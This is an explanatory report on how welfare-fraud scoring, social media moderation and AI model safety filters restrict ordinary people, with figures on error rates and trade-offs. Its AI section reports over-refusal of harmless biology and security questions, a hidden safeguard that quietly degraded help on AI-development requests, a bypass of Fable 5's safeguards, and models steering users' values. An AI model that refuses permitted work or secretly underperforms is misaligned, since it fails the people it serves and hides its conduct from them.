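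The extra flags meant that applicants faced more requests for bank records, more interviews and possibly more delays to payments they needed. The city stopped the project in November 2023, after spending an estimated €500,000 plus €35,000 for a consultant. It could recognize the failure within months because it had decided beforehand to count wrongful flags and had not promised that the model would pay for itself.

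The people most likely to be affected had opposed the experiment from the start. Amsterdam's Participation Council, which includes benefit recipients and their advocates, called the model disproportionate because only about 3% of applications are fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, suggested instead using an algorithm to find people who are entitled to benefits but have not claimed them.

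### Living so as not to be flagged

Some scoring systems treat ordinary features of a person's life as signs of risk. Rotterdam's model had 315 inputs, including languages, relationships, roommates and children. It was more than twice as likely to flag people with poor Dutch as people with good Dutch, and more than twice as likely to flag people in financial trouble as people who were not. When Lighthouse Reports altered the training data to make everyone a migrant mother, the model flagged more than five times as many people as when everyone was a single Dutch man.

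Denmark's welfare agency uses an algorithm called Really Single to find people who claim a single person's supplement but may be living with a partner. GIJN's *How We Did It*, an account by Amnesty International's researchers, says the algorithm looks for "unusual" or "atypical" living arrangements, terms the law does not clearly define. This could put households with several generations or more than two children at higher risk of being flagged. Another algorithm, Model Abroad, scores a person's ties to countries outside the European Economic Area. The agency told the researchers that it overwrites its records of high-risk cases, which makes it hard to learn who was wrongly flagged.

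Under such a system, a claimant could lower the risk of an investigation by living alone, refusing to take in an elderly parent or visiting relatives abroad less often, though none of these changes would make a fraudulent claim honest. If enough people made them, the agency's predictions might improve because the system had changed how claimants behaved.

There is good evidence that people are afraid, but much less evidence that this changes how they live. The Danish researchers conducted 34 interviews and two focus groups with officials, experts and people affected by the system. One person compared being investigated to "sitting at the end of the gun", and disabled recipients said constant scrutiny strained their mental health. Some people were too afraid of reprisals to take part.

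Organizations for disabled people and migrants helped recruit participants, so we can't tell from the interviews how common such fears are. The researchers also didn't measure how many people changed their households or gave up benefits. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) also reports "chilling effects" in marginalized communities. Measuring these effects would require comparing claims by similar people in places with and without scoring, ideally before and after scoring began.

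The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes a survey of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain that compared benefit recipients with everyone else. Participants chose between a human decision after a longer wait, such as eight weeks, and a faster AI decision with a 5 to 30% higher risk of wrongful rejection. Recipients were more reluctant than non-recipients to accept the AI. Non-recipients overestimated how much recipients would trust it, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. The option of appealing to a human increased trust only slightly.

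These choices suggest that a government can't rely on general public opinion to learn what recipients will accept. But they were hypothetical choices about awarding benefits, so they don't show what recipients think of fraud scoring.

### The case for scoring claimants

Benefit fraud takes money from taxpayers and from other people who need support. Finding mistakes early can also help the person who made them, because an overpayment that lasts two years leaves a much larger debt than one that lasts a month. Rotterdam gave this as a reason to detect changes quickly.

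An agency that doesn't use scores still has to decide whom to check. In the 10,000-claimant example, finding 180 overpaid people through random checks would require investigating about 6,000 claimants, of whom 5,820 would have done nothing wrong. Using the model, the agency would find the same number while investigating 970 people who had done nothing wrong. Until 2007, Amsterdam avoided choosing by visiting every applicant's home, which was even-handed but very intrusive.

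Real models may offer a much smaller advantage. Rotterdam's own evaluation found its model only 50% more accurate than random selection. If random checks find irregularities in 21% of cases, the model would find them in about 315 of every 1,000 investigations instead of 210, and the other 685 investigations would find nothing. Amnesty International finds very little published evidence that risk profiling works in practice and wants states to ban it in social security. Agencies that use a model still need some random checks, because without them they can't know how common overpayment is or whether the model is better than chance.

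Amsterdam found that caseworkers are biased too, and it returned to relying on them when it ended Smart Check. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that this decision also had consequences. A model can at least be tested on thousands of cases before it affects anyone.

Too little checking can also be expensive. The Dutch government paid at least €30,000 each to 44,000 people as victims of the childcare affair. Sources in NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) claim that at least 20,000 of them were not victims, which would put unjustified payments at €600 million or more. They say officials had records that could have settled many cases but feared appearing to distrust parents again. The finance ministry says nobody can establish the number without reassessing every file.

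These arguments support using a score to decide whose file an official should read first, but not stopping payments before anyone has read the file or reclaiming a year's benefits over a missing signature. An agency can keep paying while it checks and treat the money it does not recover as the cost of a buffer.

### What European law allows

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. An agency may therefore argue that the rule doesn't apply when an official makes the final decision, however quickly. National law can also authorize exceptions, but it must include safeguards.

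The EU's Court of Justice made that argument harder to make in December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company Schufa. It ruled that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the organization that receives the score relies on it heavily. In February 2025 the court added that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how such a system used their data, and that a complex formula is not enough.

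Other rules apply even when a human makes the decision. In 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legal basis for SyRI, a Dutch system that combined records from many agencies to detect fraud. The court held that the system violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not check how it worked. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the finance minister €2.75 million over the childcare affair (*Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021). According to GDPR Enforcement Tracker's summary, the tax authority had kept data on dual nationality and used them in its automatic risk classification, although it didn't need them.

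The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. These systems will have to meet requirements for risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. The requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers moved that year to postpone them until December 2027. The Act also bans some forms of social scoring, such as treating people badly because of behavior in an unrelated part of their lives.

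These laws mostly govern how an agency selects people and reaches a decision. National benefit law still largely determines how much the agency can reclaim for a small mistake and whether a family keeps its income during an investigation.

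## Does content moderation remove harmful posts or change what people say?

A wrongful flag on social media usually removes one post, which is less serious than the loss of income a family can suffer from a wrongful fraud flag. But platforms make these decisions on a much larger scale. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, removed millions of pieces of content every day in December 2024, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025).

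The controlled quantity is usually prevalence, the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. A platform can lower prevalence by removing such posts or by getting people to stop writing them, and the measure doesn't distinguish between the two.

### From a score to a suspension

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) describes how Facebook enforced its rule against violence and incitement. A classifier gave each new comment a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it was to break the rule. Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold, so people saw them only if they chose to view all comments. It deleted comments that scored above a higher threshold and warned their authors. Authors with another recent violation also could not post for 24 hours.

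Users can also report posts, which human reviewers may then check. Violations can stay on an account's record as strikes, and enough strikes can lead to a long or permanent suspension. The author can appeal.

Deleting a comment affects something a person has already said, while a suspension affects the person, because it blocks whatever they would have said next, including posts that break no rule. Under the excess clause, the test for both measures is whether the platform removed more options than it needed to.

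### Where to set the threshold

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood et al., 2026) measured the trade-off between missing hateful posts and wrongly removing others, using 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022. Trained native speakers judged about 0.29% of them hateful under Twitter's policy. The best classifiers for each language ranked roughly half of the hateful tweets in the top 3.2%.

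Those averages imply 2,900 hateful tweets per million. A platform that removed the top 3.2% of a million tweets would delete 32,000 to catch about 1,450 hateful ones, so more than 95% of its removals would be mistakes. As with benefit fraud, the error rate is high because the target is rare. If the platform removed only the top 0.5%, or 5,000 tweets, it would miss more than half of the hateful ones. About 1,900 of the tweets it removed would be merely offensive, meaning crude or aggressive but not an attack on a protected group.

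No threshold caught most of the hateful tweets while leaving most harmless ones alone. GPT-5.1, a leading AI model in late 2025, had the same problem. It caught most of the hateful tweets but also flagged many that weren't hateful. Newer models may do better, but even the human annotators agreed only moderately about borderline cases.

Hiring more reviewers makes the trade-off less severe, because they would reduce exposure to hate without thousands of wrongful deletions. Classifiers rank tweets well enough that reviewers can read the highest-scoring ones and make the final decision. In Tonneau and colleagues' simulation, the moderators Twitter reported having could prevent about a quarter of users' exposure to hate. Preventing 80% of exposure to English-language hate would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue.

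Five months after they were posted, 80% of hateful tweets were still on Twitter, and violent ones were no more likely to be gone than the rest. A platform can leave up a lot of abuse while wrongly deleting a lot of harmless posts.

### What people do after a deletion

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, one of whom worked at Meta, used Facebook's deletion threshold as a natural experiment. A comment that scores just above the threshold is nearly identical to one just below it, but Facebook is much more likely to delete it. Some comments below the threshold also disappear, for example because users report them, so the researchers estimated the effect of a deletion as

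(change in later behavior at the threshold) / (change in the probability of deletion at the threshold)

Suppose deletion becomes 50 percentage points more likely at the threshold, and authors just above it average 0.06 fewer violations over the next week than those just below. The estimated effect of a deletion is then 0.06/0.5, or 0.12 fewer violations.

The data covered 412 million comments by 1.3 million American adults in the summer of 2022. For authors without a recent violation, the effects of a deletion were:

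| Outcome | Over 7 days | Over 28 days | Range of uncertainty at 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments and posts written | −4.6 (from about 13) | −2.0 | −10.1 to +6.1 |
| Comments Facebook later hid or deleted | −0.12 (from about 0.23) | −0.19 | −0.29 to −0.09 |

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that deletion deterred people from breaking the rules but not from commenting. The evidence that it deterred rule-breaking is good, at least for comments near the threshold. The conclusion about commenting is less certain, because the 28-day range includes both a full recovery and a loss twice as large as the first week's.

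Deletion also affected other people in the conversation. In threads with 20 or fewer comments, it reduced the number of later comments by about 13. Facebook would have hidden or deleted about one of those for breaking its rules. Some of the other dozen or so may have been angry replies to a threat, and some people may have continued the conversation elsewhere.

The study counts a violation only when Facebook acts on a comment, so a user who learned to make the same threat in words the classifier didn't recognize would appear to have reformed.

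Repeat offenders, who also received the 24-hour suspension, had about 0.28 fewer violations over the following 28 days. People who received only a warning had 0.19 fewer, which isn't clearly different because the uncertainty ranges overlap. This gives little support to the claim that the suspension was needed, but it doesn't prove that it was unnecessary, since the two groups may differ in other ways.

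A platform can also try to influence people before they post. Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, describe an earlier randomized trial on Twitter that prompted people to reconsider offensive replies. Those who were prompted sent fewer offensive replies and later wrote fewer offensive tweets, although they could ignore the prompt.

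### Hiding posts without telling anyone

On Facebook, hiding a comment had no detectable effect on what its author did later. Grüning and Katsaros suggest this is because Facebook tells people when it deletes their comments but not when it hides them.

The researchers also ran two trials with 100,000 users each on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbors. In the first, the platform hid comments only after someone reported them, which reduced views of offensive comments by 12%. In the second, which began in November 2023, software scored posts as soon as people wrote them, and views of offensive posts fell by 95%. Users in both trials did not visit, read or write significantly more or less than the control group, and they wrote just as much offensive content.

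These trials randomized readers rather than authors. Seeing less abuse didn't change how the readers behaved, but the trials didn't test what happens to people who lose their own audience.

Hidden filtering comes close to acting on a post without changing its author, but authors can't contest a decision they don't know about. They can still post, but almost nobody may see their posts. Users call this shadow banning and have to guess whether it has happened to them. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) cites a survey in which 44% of users who believed they were shadow banned had inferred it from a drop in engagement, and 42% had checked from a second account.

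A drop in views is weak evidence that the platform penalized a post, because views can also fall when the topic is less interesting or the author posts at a bad time. Some users will therefore think they were punished when they weren't, and may start avoiding subjects that the platform never restricted.

### Coded words

Other users keep the subject and change the words. On TikTok, people write "unalive" instead of "kill". *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) describes a study that collected 70 examples of such vocabulary by interviewing content creators. Interviews can help explain why people use coded words, but they don't measure how often people use them.

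*When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) found coded terms in at least 11% of 1,755 potentially harmful videos from teenagers' feeds on the video apps Douyin and Kwai. Some of the terms were everyday phrases, such as "roller skating", that had acquired a second meaning.

All the videos in that sample were potentially harmful, so the figure mainly describes evasion by the people moderation is aimed at. It doesn't measure how often someone avoids the word "suicide" in a post about losing a friend, or decides not to write the post. Researchers can't count unwritten posts, but they could randomly vary the moderation threshold between groups of users, tell the users about it, and compare what each group writes about sensitive but permitted subjects.

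### Closing whole communities on Reddit

In June 2020 Reddit banned about 2,000 of its forums, known as subreddits, for persistent hate speech. In *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences*, Cima, Tessa and colleagues (2024) followed 16,828 regular members of the 15 most popular banned subreddits. They compared these members' comments elsewhere on Reddit, over seven months before and after the ban, with those of regular users of large general forums.

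After the ban closed their forums, about 15.6% of members stopped commenting on Reddit, compared with fewer than 2% of a comparison group. Those who stayed became 4.1% less toxic on average, but about 5% of users became more than 70% more toxic. The ban therefore seems to have worked more by closing forums and driving people away than by changing how the remaining members spoke.

The ban also closed the 15 forums to members who had broken no rules. About 194,000 people had commented in them in the months before the ban, and the study doesn't establish how many of those people had posted hate speech.

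Whether the ban was excessive depends partly on whether a milder measure would have worked. Reddit had earlier quarantined one of the forums, r/The_Donald, removing it from search results and making visitors confirm that they wanted to enter. According to Cima and colleagues' summary of the research, one group of studies found that quarantine and later restrictions reduced toxicity and activity, but that members became more polarized and shared less accurate news. Other researchers found that the quarantine had little effect on racist and misogynistic comments.

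Some members of banned forums moved to other websites. Most became much less active, but one group became more toxic and more radical. Reddit's figures would improve when these people left, regardless of what they said elsewhere.

### Meta loosens its rules

In January 2025 Meta substantially loosened its moderation. It estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, excluding those aimed at large spam attacks. The company raised its thresholds for removal, added extra reviews before some removals and switched off automated systems that made too many errors. It also relied more on users' reports for less severe violations.

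Meta also changed the rules themselves. *More Hate, Fewer Protections* (Sherman, Toledo and Garfield, 2025) describes how the company ended third-party fact-checking in the United States and, worldwide, allowed more kinds of statements about immigrants, women and LGBTQ people.

By the end of March 2025, Meta reported half as many enforcement mistakes in the United States, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%. In the first quarter of 2025, the prevalence of bullying on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, and the prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the share of removals that were correct by the middle of 2026 at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram.

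When a platform removes far fewer posts, its mistakes can fall sharply while its accuracy rises by a fairly small amount. Suppose it used to make 100 removals, 15 of them mistaken, and now makes 50, 4 of them mistaken. Mistakes have fallen by almost three-quarters and accuracy has risen from 85% to 92%, but correct removals have fallen from 85 to 46. Removals at Meta did fall sharply. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025) reports that the company took down 3.4 million pieces of hateful conduct in the first quarter of 2025, compared with 7.4 million a year earlier.

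Meta calculates all these accuracy and prevalence figures itself, and it counts violations of its current rules. A slur or insult that broke the old rules but not the new ones no longer adds to prevalence, and removing it would now count as a mistake. Stable prevalence therefore doesn't show that people see as little abuse as before. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) also attributes several increases largely to changes in how reviewers label samples.

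The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that campaigns for stronger moderation, applied the same categories to both periods. It used AI models to classify nearly 8 million Facebook comments directed at 100 members of the US House of Representatives, half from each party. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* (2026) gives the totals for the six months before and after the change. Dividing them by the number of comments gives a less dramatic picture:

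| Type of comment | Before | After | Per 10,000 comments, before | Per 10,000 comments, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of violence | 1,800 | 7,600 | 8 | 14 |
| Hate | 6,900 | About 30,000 | 31 | 54 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 71 | 71 |
| All comments | 2.2 million | 5.6 million | | |

Much of the increase came from people posting more comments, which the researchers link to Meta's decision to recommend more political content. Bullying stayed the same as a share of comments, while the shares of threats and hate each rose by roughly 70%. But the total number of threats matters more than their share to a politician receiving them.

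The study had no comparison group, and the second period coincided with the start of a new presidency. The AI's labels were about 79% accurate. The researchers presumably couldn't see comments that Facebook had already deleted, so they can't tell whether people wrote more abuse or Meta removed less of it. Meta questioned the findings and said hate speech stayed stable throughout 2025 by its own measure.

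### Abuse can silence people too

Less moderation doesn't necessarily produce more speech, because people may stop posting if they expect threats in reply. In Sherman and colleagues' 2025 survey of 7,032 users of Meta's platforms, 77% said they felt less safe expressing themselves than before Meta reduced its moderation. The three advocacy groups behind the survey recruited people from their own audiences and say the results don't apply to users in general. The survey also didn't measure how much people posted.

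Imran Ahmed, who heads the Center for Countering Digital Hate, says members of Congress admit in private that fear of being targeted affects how they vote (*Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen After Meta Cuts Back*, Security Management, 2026).

In the Nextdoor trials, people didn't write more when the platform hid almost all offensive posts, which is some evidence that such posts don't widely discourage people from writing. But Nextdoor users join under their real names, and they saw few offensive posts to begin with. An average over 100,000 people could also miss a large effect on the few who receive most of the abuse.

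We have no good measurement of how much speech Meta's change added or removed overall, but its two parts, simpler rules and an attempt to make fewer mistakes, can be judged separately. FIRE, an American free-speech group, welcomed both. The digital rights group EFF (2025) welcomed the attempt to reduce automated errors, some of which had censored LGBTQ content, but condemned the new rules for allowing more attacks on LGBTQ people. EFF's position is consistent because a platform can require stronger evidence before it deletes a post without changing what it prohibits.

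### Appeals under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to notify users whose posts they remove or demote. Users can challenge the decision with the platform and then take it to an independent dispute body. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users had appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms, which reversed 30% of them. In the first half of 2025, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions to enforce their own terms, not to remove content reported as illegal.

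The 30% figure for appealed decisions is consistent with Meta's claim that about nine in ten removals are correct. People are more likely to appeal when they think the platform was wrong, so appealed decisions aren't a random sample.

The same caution applies to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026). Between April 2025 and March 2026, this dispute body was able to review the content in almost 3,000 user disputes, and it disagreed with the platform in 59% of them. It overturned 52% of the removals it reviewed and 63% of the decisions to leave up a post that someone had reported as harmful.

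An appeal is a weak substitute for an override. The Centre took 65 days on average to reach a decision, long after most posts have lost their audience, and platforms don't have to follow its rulings.

People with suspended accounts have even less protection. They submitted more than 5,000 eligible disputes, but platforms supplied the content the Centre needed in fewer than 150 of the cases it had decided by the end of March 2026. When a platform sends nothing, the Centre can rule for the user by default, but the platform may still keep the account closed.

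## Do the safety filters on AI assistants constrain ordinary users?

More than a billion people now use AI assistants. The companies that run them filter even private questions that no other person would have seen, while social media platforms moderate what people publish. The controlled quantity is the amount of dangerous help an assistant gives, such as working attack code or instructions for a weapon. Companies rarely learn what people do with the answers, so they mostly measure a stand-in, the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer.

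### Layers of protection

The first layer is the model itself, which developers train to decline dangerous requests and answer harmless ones. The second is a set of separate classifiers that score questions and answers during the conversation. If a score is high, the software can block the answer or pass the question to a weaker model.

Other safety layers act on the user. Age-estimation systems predict whether a user is under 18, and the prediction changes what the assistant will discuss. Users can lose their accounts for serious or repeated violations, much as they can after strikes on social media. In rare cases, staff read a conversation and report the user to the police.

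After a refusal, people can usually still consult a book, a search engine or another assistant. An account suspension or a police visit can be more serious, because the account may contain months of work and the visit cannot be undone.

### Harmless questions that the model refuses

Wrongful refusals used to be common. XSTest, a 2023 set of 250 harmless questions, included some that sounded dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Meta's Llama 2 model refused 38% of the 250 questions outright.

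Recent models do far better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 compares several of the company's models on harmless and harmful requests in 16 sensitive areas and seven languages. Anthropic tested each model alone and with the safety instructions it adds on claude.ai, but without the separate classifiers.

| Model | Harmless requests refused, model alone | Harmless requests refused, with instructions | Harmful requests that got a harmful answer, model alone | Harmful requests that got a harmful answer, with instructions |
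|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 5.33% | 0.47% |
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 3.06% | 0.46% |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 3.66% | 1.46% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 3.33% | 0.80% |

The instructions made every model safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. Suppose people send Fable 5.1 a million requests on sensitive subjects, and 1% of them are harmful. The instructions would prevent 486 harmful answers and cause about 3,400 refusals of harmless requests, or about seven for each harmful answer prevented. That tradeoff may be good if the harmful answers concern weapons and poor if they concern recreational drugs.

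The trade-off between refusing harmless requests and giving harmful answers isn't fixed, because a better model can do less of both. With the instructions, Fable 5 did less of both than Sonnet 5. But an update can also reduce one and increase the other. On coding tests related to cybersecurity, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

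Anthropic wrote and graded these tests itself, and its grading was deliberately strict. In one case, Fable 5.1 declined to name a drug dose but explained how to make an injection safer. The graders flagged responses like this for their procedural detail, even though many of the responses discouraged drug use. That answer might prevent an infection in someone who is going to inject anyway, so some of the "harmful" answers in the table may have been useful.

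### Harmless questions that a classifier blocks

Classifiers have restricted people more than the models' own refusals. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers passed questions on certain topics to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledges that the company tuned the classifiers conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, counting both correct and mistaken triggers.

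That average hides large differences between users. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back to the older model on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, recorded refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. In Anthropic's tests, the model alone had refused 0.01% of harmless requests. The question sets differ, but a gap that large suggests the classifiers caused most of the refusals. A person who used Fable 5 for recipes and cover letters may never have noticed them, while a biology student could hardly use it for coursework.

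*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the System Card*, a commentary on LessWrong, defends the arrangement by arguing that Anthropic would never have given the public an unfiltered Fable, so the alternative was Opus all the time instead of 5% of the time. This is a strong argument that the release of Fable 5 didn't leave users worse off, since it gave them new options even with the filters. It is a weaker defense of any particular threshold, because the excess clause also depends on whether a more precise filter could have given the same protection.

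Later events suggest that one could, at least in part. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a way around the safeguards had prompted US export controls, and that the models returned around the start of July with a new classifier. Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut its biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false positives. The company still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could serve both medicine and weapons.

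Fable 5.1, released in September, blocks less defensive security work than Fable 5 did. Anthropic lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to work from. The company expects to keep blocking some harmless uses because the new model is more capable.

Researchers and security teams with legitimate reasons can apply for Mythos, the same model with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes separate verification programs for life sciences and cybersecurity. These programs are a slow way to override the filters, and they suit a hospital laboratory or a security firm better than a student or hobbyist with no organization to vouch for them.

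Users can notice a refusal, but one of Fable 5's original safeguards was hidden. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes a system card passage in which Anthropic explains that it limited Claude's effectiveness on requests to help develop advanced AI models, because recent models could speed up their own development. An engineer who received a poor answer couldn't tell whether the cause was an ordinary mistake or the safeguard, and so, as with shadow banning, couldn't contest the restriction.

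### When a refusal is worth its cost

These filters guard against serious harms. Anthropic judges that the model behind Fable 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. In a test using the Firefox browser, the model produced working attacks in 245 of 250 attempts.

Suppose a share p of the people who send a certain kind of request would use the answer to do harm. Let H be the average harm that refusing one of them prevents, and C the cost of refusing someone with a good reason to ask. Refusing everyone is worthwhile if

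pH > (1 − p)C

If one person in 10,000 is dangerous, H must be about 10,000 times C. H could easily be that large for instructions that could help start an epidemic, but it almost certainly isn't for advice on picking a lock, partly because H includes only the harm a refusal prevents, and lock-picking guides are easy to find elsewhere.

A company doesn't necessarily weigh these harms in proportion to their size. A single dangerous answer can lead to headlines, lawsuits or export controls, while most people who get a wrongful refusal close the window. The operator in the 1,000-household example had a similar reason to prefer locks. Unlike a benefit agency, Anthropic has some incentive to correct false positives, because frustrated customers can move to a competitor.

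### A pause while the filters improve

In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models (its most advanced) instead of releasing them with inadequate filters. Amodei, its chief executive, disclosed the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that the company's misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

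This is separate from the company's decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks. No specific incident prompted that delay, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

The release pause makes Anthropic bear some of the cost of an imperfect filter through lost sales, and it gives engineers time to reduce misuse without simply lowering the threshold and blocking more biologists. Users keep the models they already have, but the pause isn't clearly less restrictive for them than a crude filter. By the LessWrong commentary's reasoning, a pause leaves everyone with an older model all the time, while a crude filter gives users an older model only when it triggers. The case for waiting therefore depends on how much harm the existing classifiers would have missed.

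### Guessing who is a child

Age estimation spread after families blamed chatbots for teenagers' deaths. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son and given him information about methods. OpenAI announced the next month that it would estimate users' ages, and began doing so on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. Character.AI, whose users talk to fictional characters, faced similar lawsuits and stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025.

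OpenAI's system estimates whether a user is under 18 from the age they have stated, how long the account has existed, what times of day they are active and how they use the service. If the estimate is under 18 or inconclusive, ChatGPT applies extra restrictions on content such as graphic violence, sexual role play and depictions of self-harm. An adult who is wrongly restricted can remove the restrictions by proving their age to an outside company, for example with a selfie.

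That lets adults override the restriction, but they have to hand over a photograph or an identity document to regain what they had before, and such records can leak. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at an outside contractor may have exposed identity photographs of about 70,000 users, some of whom had submitted them to appeal an age decision. Even if the system misjudged only 1% of adults, it would wrongly restrict a million of every 100 million.

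Children are the declared target of these restrictions, so only the excess clause can apply to them. It is easy to justify withholding sexual role play from a 13-year-old, but harder to justify blocking a 17-year-old's questions about sexuality or an abusive parent, especially if the teenager has nobody else to ask. OpenAI's parental controls can also notify parents when a teenager seems to be in acute distress, which could save a life but could also endanger a child whose distress is about the parents.

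### Reporting users to the police

In August 2025 OpenAI said that it sends conversations in which users appear to be planning to harm others to a small team of human reviewers. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm, the company may alert the police. At the time it did not refer cases of self-harm to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. In September it said that if a user under 18 was having suicidal thoughts, it would try to contact the parents, and would contact the authorities if it could not reach them and harm seemed imminent.

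A shooting in Canada then led OpenAI to refer more cases to the police. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over violent content. Staff had considered telling the police but decided the case did not meet the company's standard of a credible and imminent threat. After the shooting, OpenAI said it would now refer such an account. It no longer expected a user to have discussed a target, a method and a time before it made a referral. It also set up a direct contact with the Canadian police.

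We can't know whether a report in June would have prevented the attack. Stopping one such attack would justify wrongly suspecting many people, but a lower threshold for reporting applies to everyone who writes about violence, including novelists and people describing a nightmare. Suppose 1,000 of a billion users are planning an attack. A classifier that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 0.01% of everyone else would flag 900 attackers and about 100,000 other people. Reviewers can remove most of those errors, but only by reading private conversations, and they have to judge intent from text alone.

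The number of people in distress is far larger. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Sending police to many of them would risk frightening confrontations, and others might stop confiding in an assistant that could have directed them to help. How the assistant itself responds therefore matters a great deal. Anthropic found that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 very rarely refused requests wrongly, but it also found some regressions in how they responded to users who discussed suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with these by changing claude.ai's instructions.

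An AI company decides whom it reports to the police but can't control what they do with the report. Police could treat it as grounds for suspicion long afterward, as they did with Chicago's list of people at risk, so the company has good reason to require specific evidence before reporting anyone.

### What companies say about paternalism

In their published principles, the companies mostly reject paternalism toward adults. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave, lists needless refusals, unrequested moralizing and assuming bad intent on thin evidence as failures. If an adult wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally favor their autonomy. Under the constitution, Claude should also imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message. Some tasks are dangerous enough to decline even if only one sender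 in a million would misuse them, which is the reasoning behind the inequality above.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in September 2025 that the company wants to "treat our adult users like adults" but puts safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teenagers. He acknowledged that asking some adults for identification compromises their privacy, but considered the tradeoff worthwhile.

A classifier that blocks a whole subject makes little use of these principles. Claude may consider a toxicologist's explanation and decide to help, but the classifier, which is separate software, can still block the answer because of its topic.

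### HumanAgencyBench

An assistant can also limit people without refusing anything, for example by steering them toward choices it treats as sensible. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, tested 25 language models for behaviors that support human agency, which they define as a person's capacity to willfully shape their future through action. The benchmark covers six behaviors:

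- asking clarifying questions when a request lacks crucial information
- avoiding value manipulation, by respecting a user's unusual priorities
- correcting misinformation the user hasn't asked about
- deferring important decisions, such as whether to quit a job, to the user
- encouraging learning, by guiding students who ask not to be told the answer
- maintaining social boundaries when a user proposes that the assistant become, say, a romantic partner

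The researchers used language models to write and check 3,000 simulated requests. Another model graded each response, starting from ten points and deducting points for each fault. In the learning test, for example, a response lost seven points for giving away the complete solution. The researchers compared the grades for a subset of responses with the judgments of 468 people.

Support for agency was low to moderate overall and varied widely between developers. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest at avoiding value manipulation, the one of the six tests that comes closest to measuring paternalism. In that test, a simulated user cared about something odd, such as palindromes, and had to choose between it and a conventional benefit, such as money. A model lost points if it steered the user toward the conventional benefit.

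Sturgeon and colleagues see a tension between supporting users' agency and training models to follow instructions. If a stressed user begs the assistant to decide whether they should leave their job, an obedient assistant would decide, but the benchmark gives a higher score to one that leaves the decision to the user, on the assumption that a brief exchange with current models is a poor basis for such a choice. Overruling a clear request for the user's own good is also paternalistic, though, and the researchers accept that some users would reasonably prefer a lower-scoring assistant.

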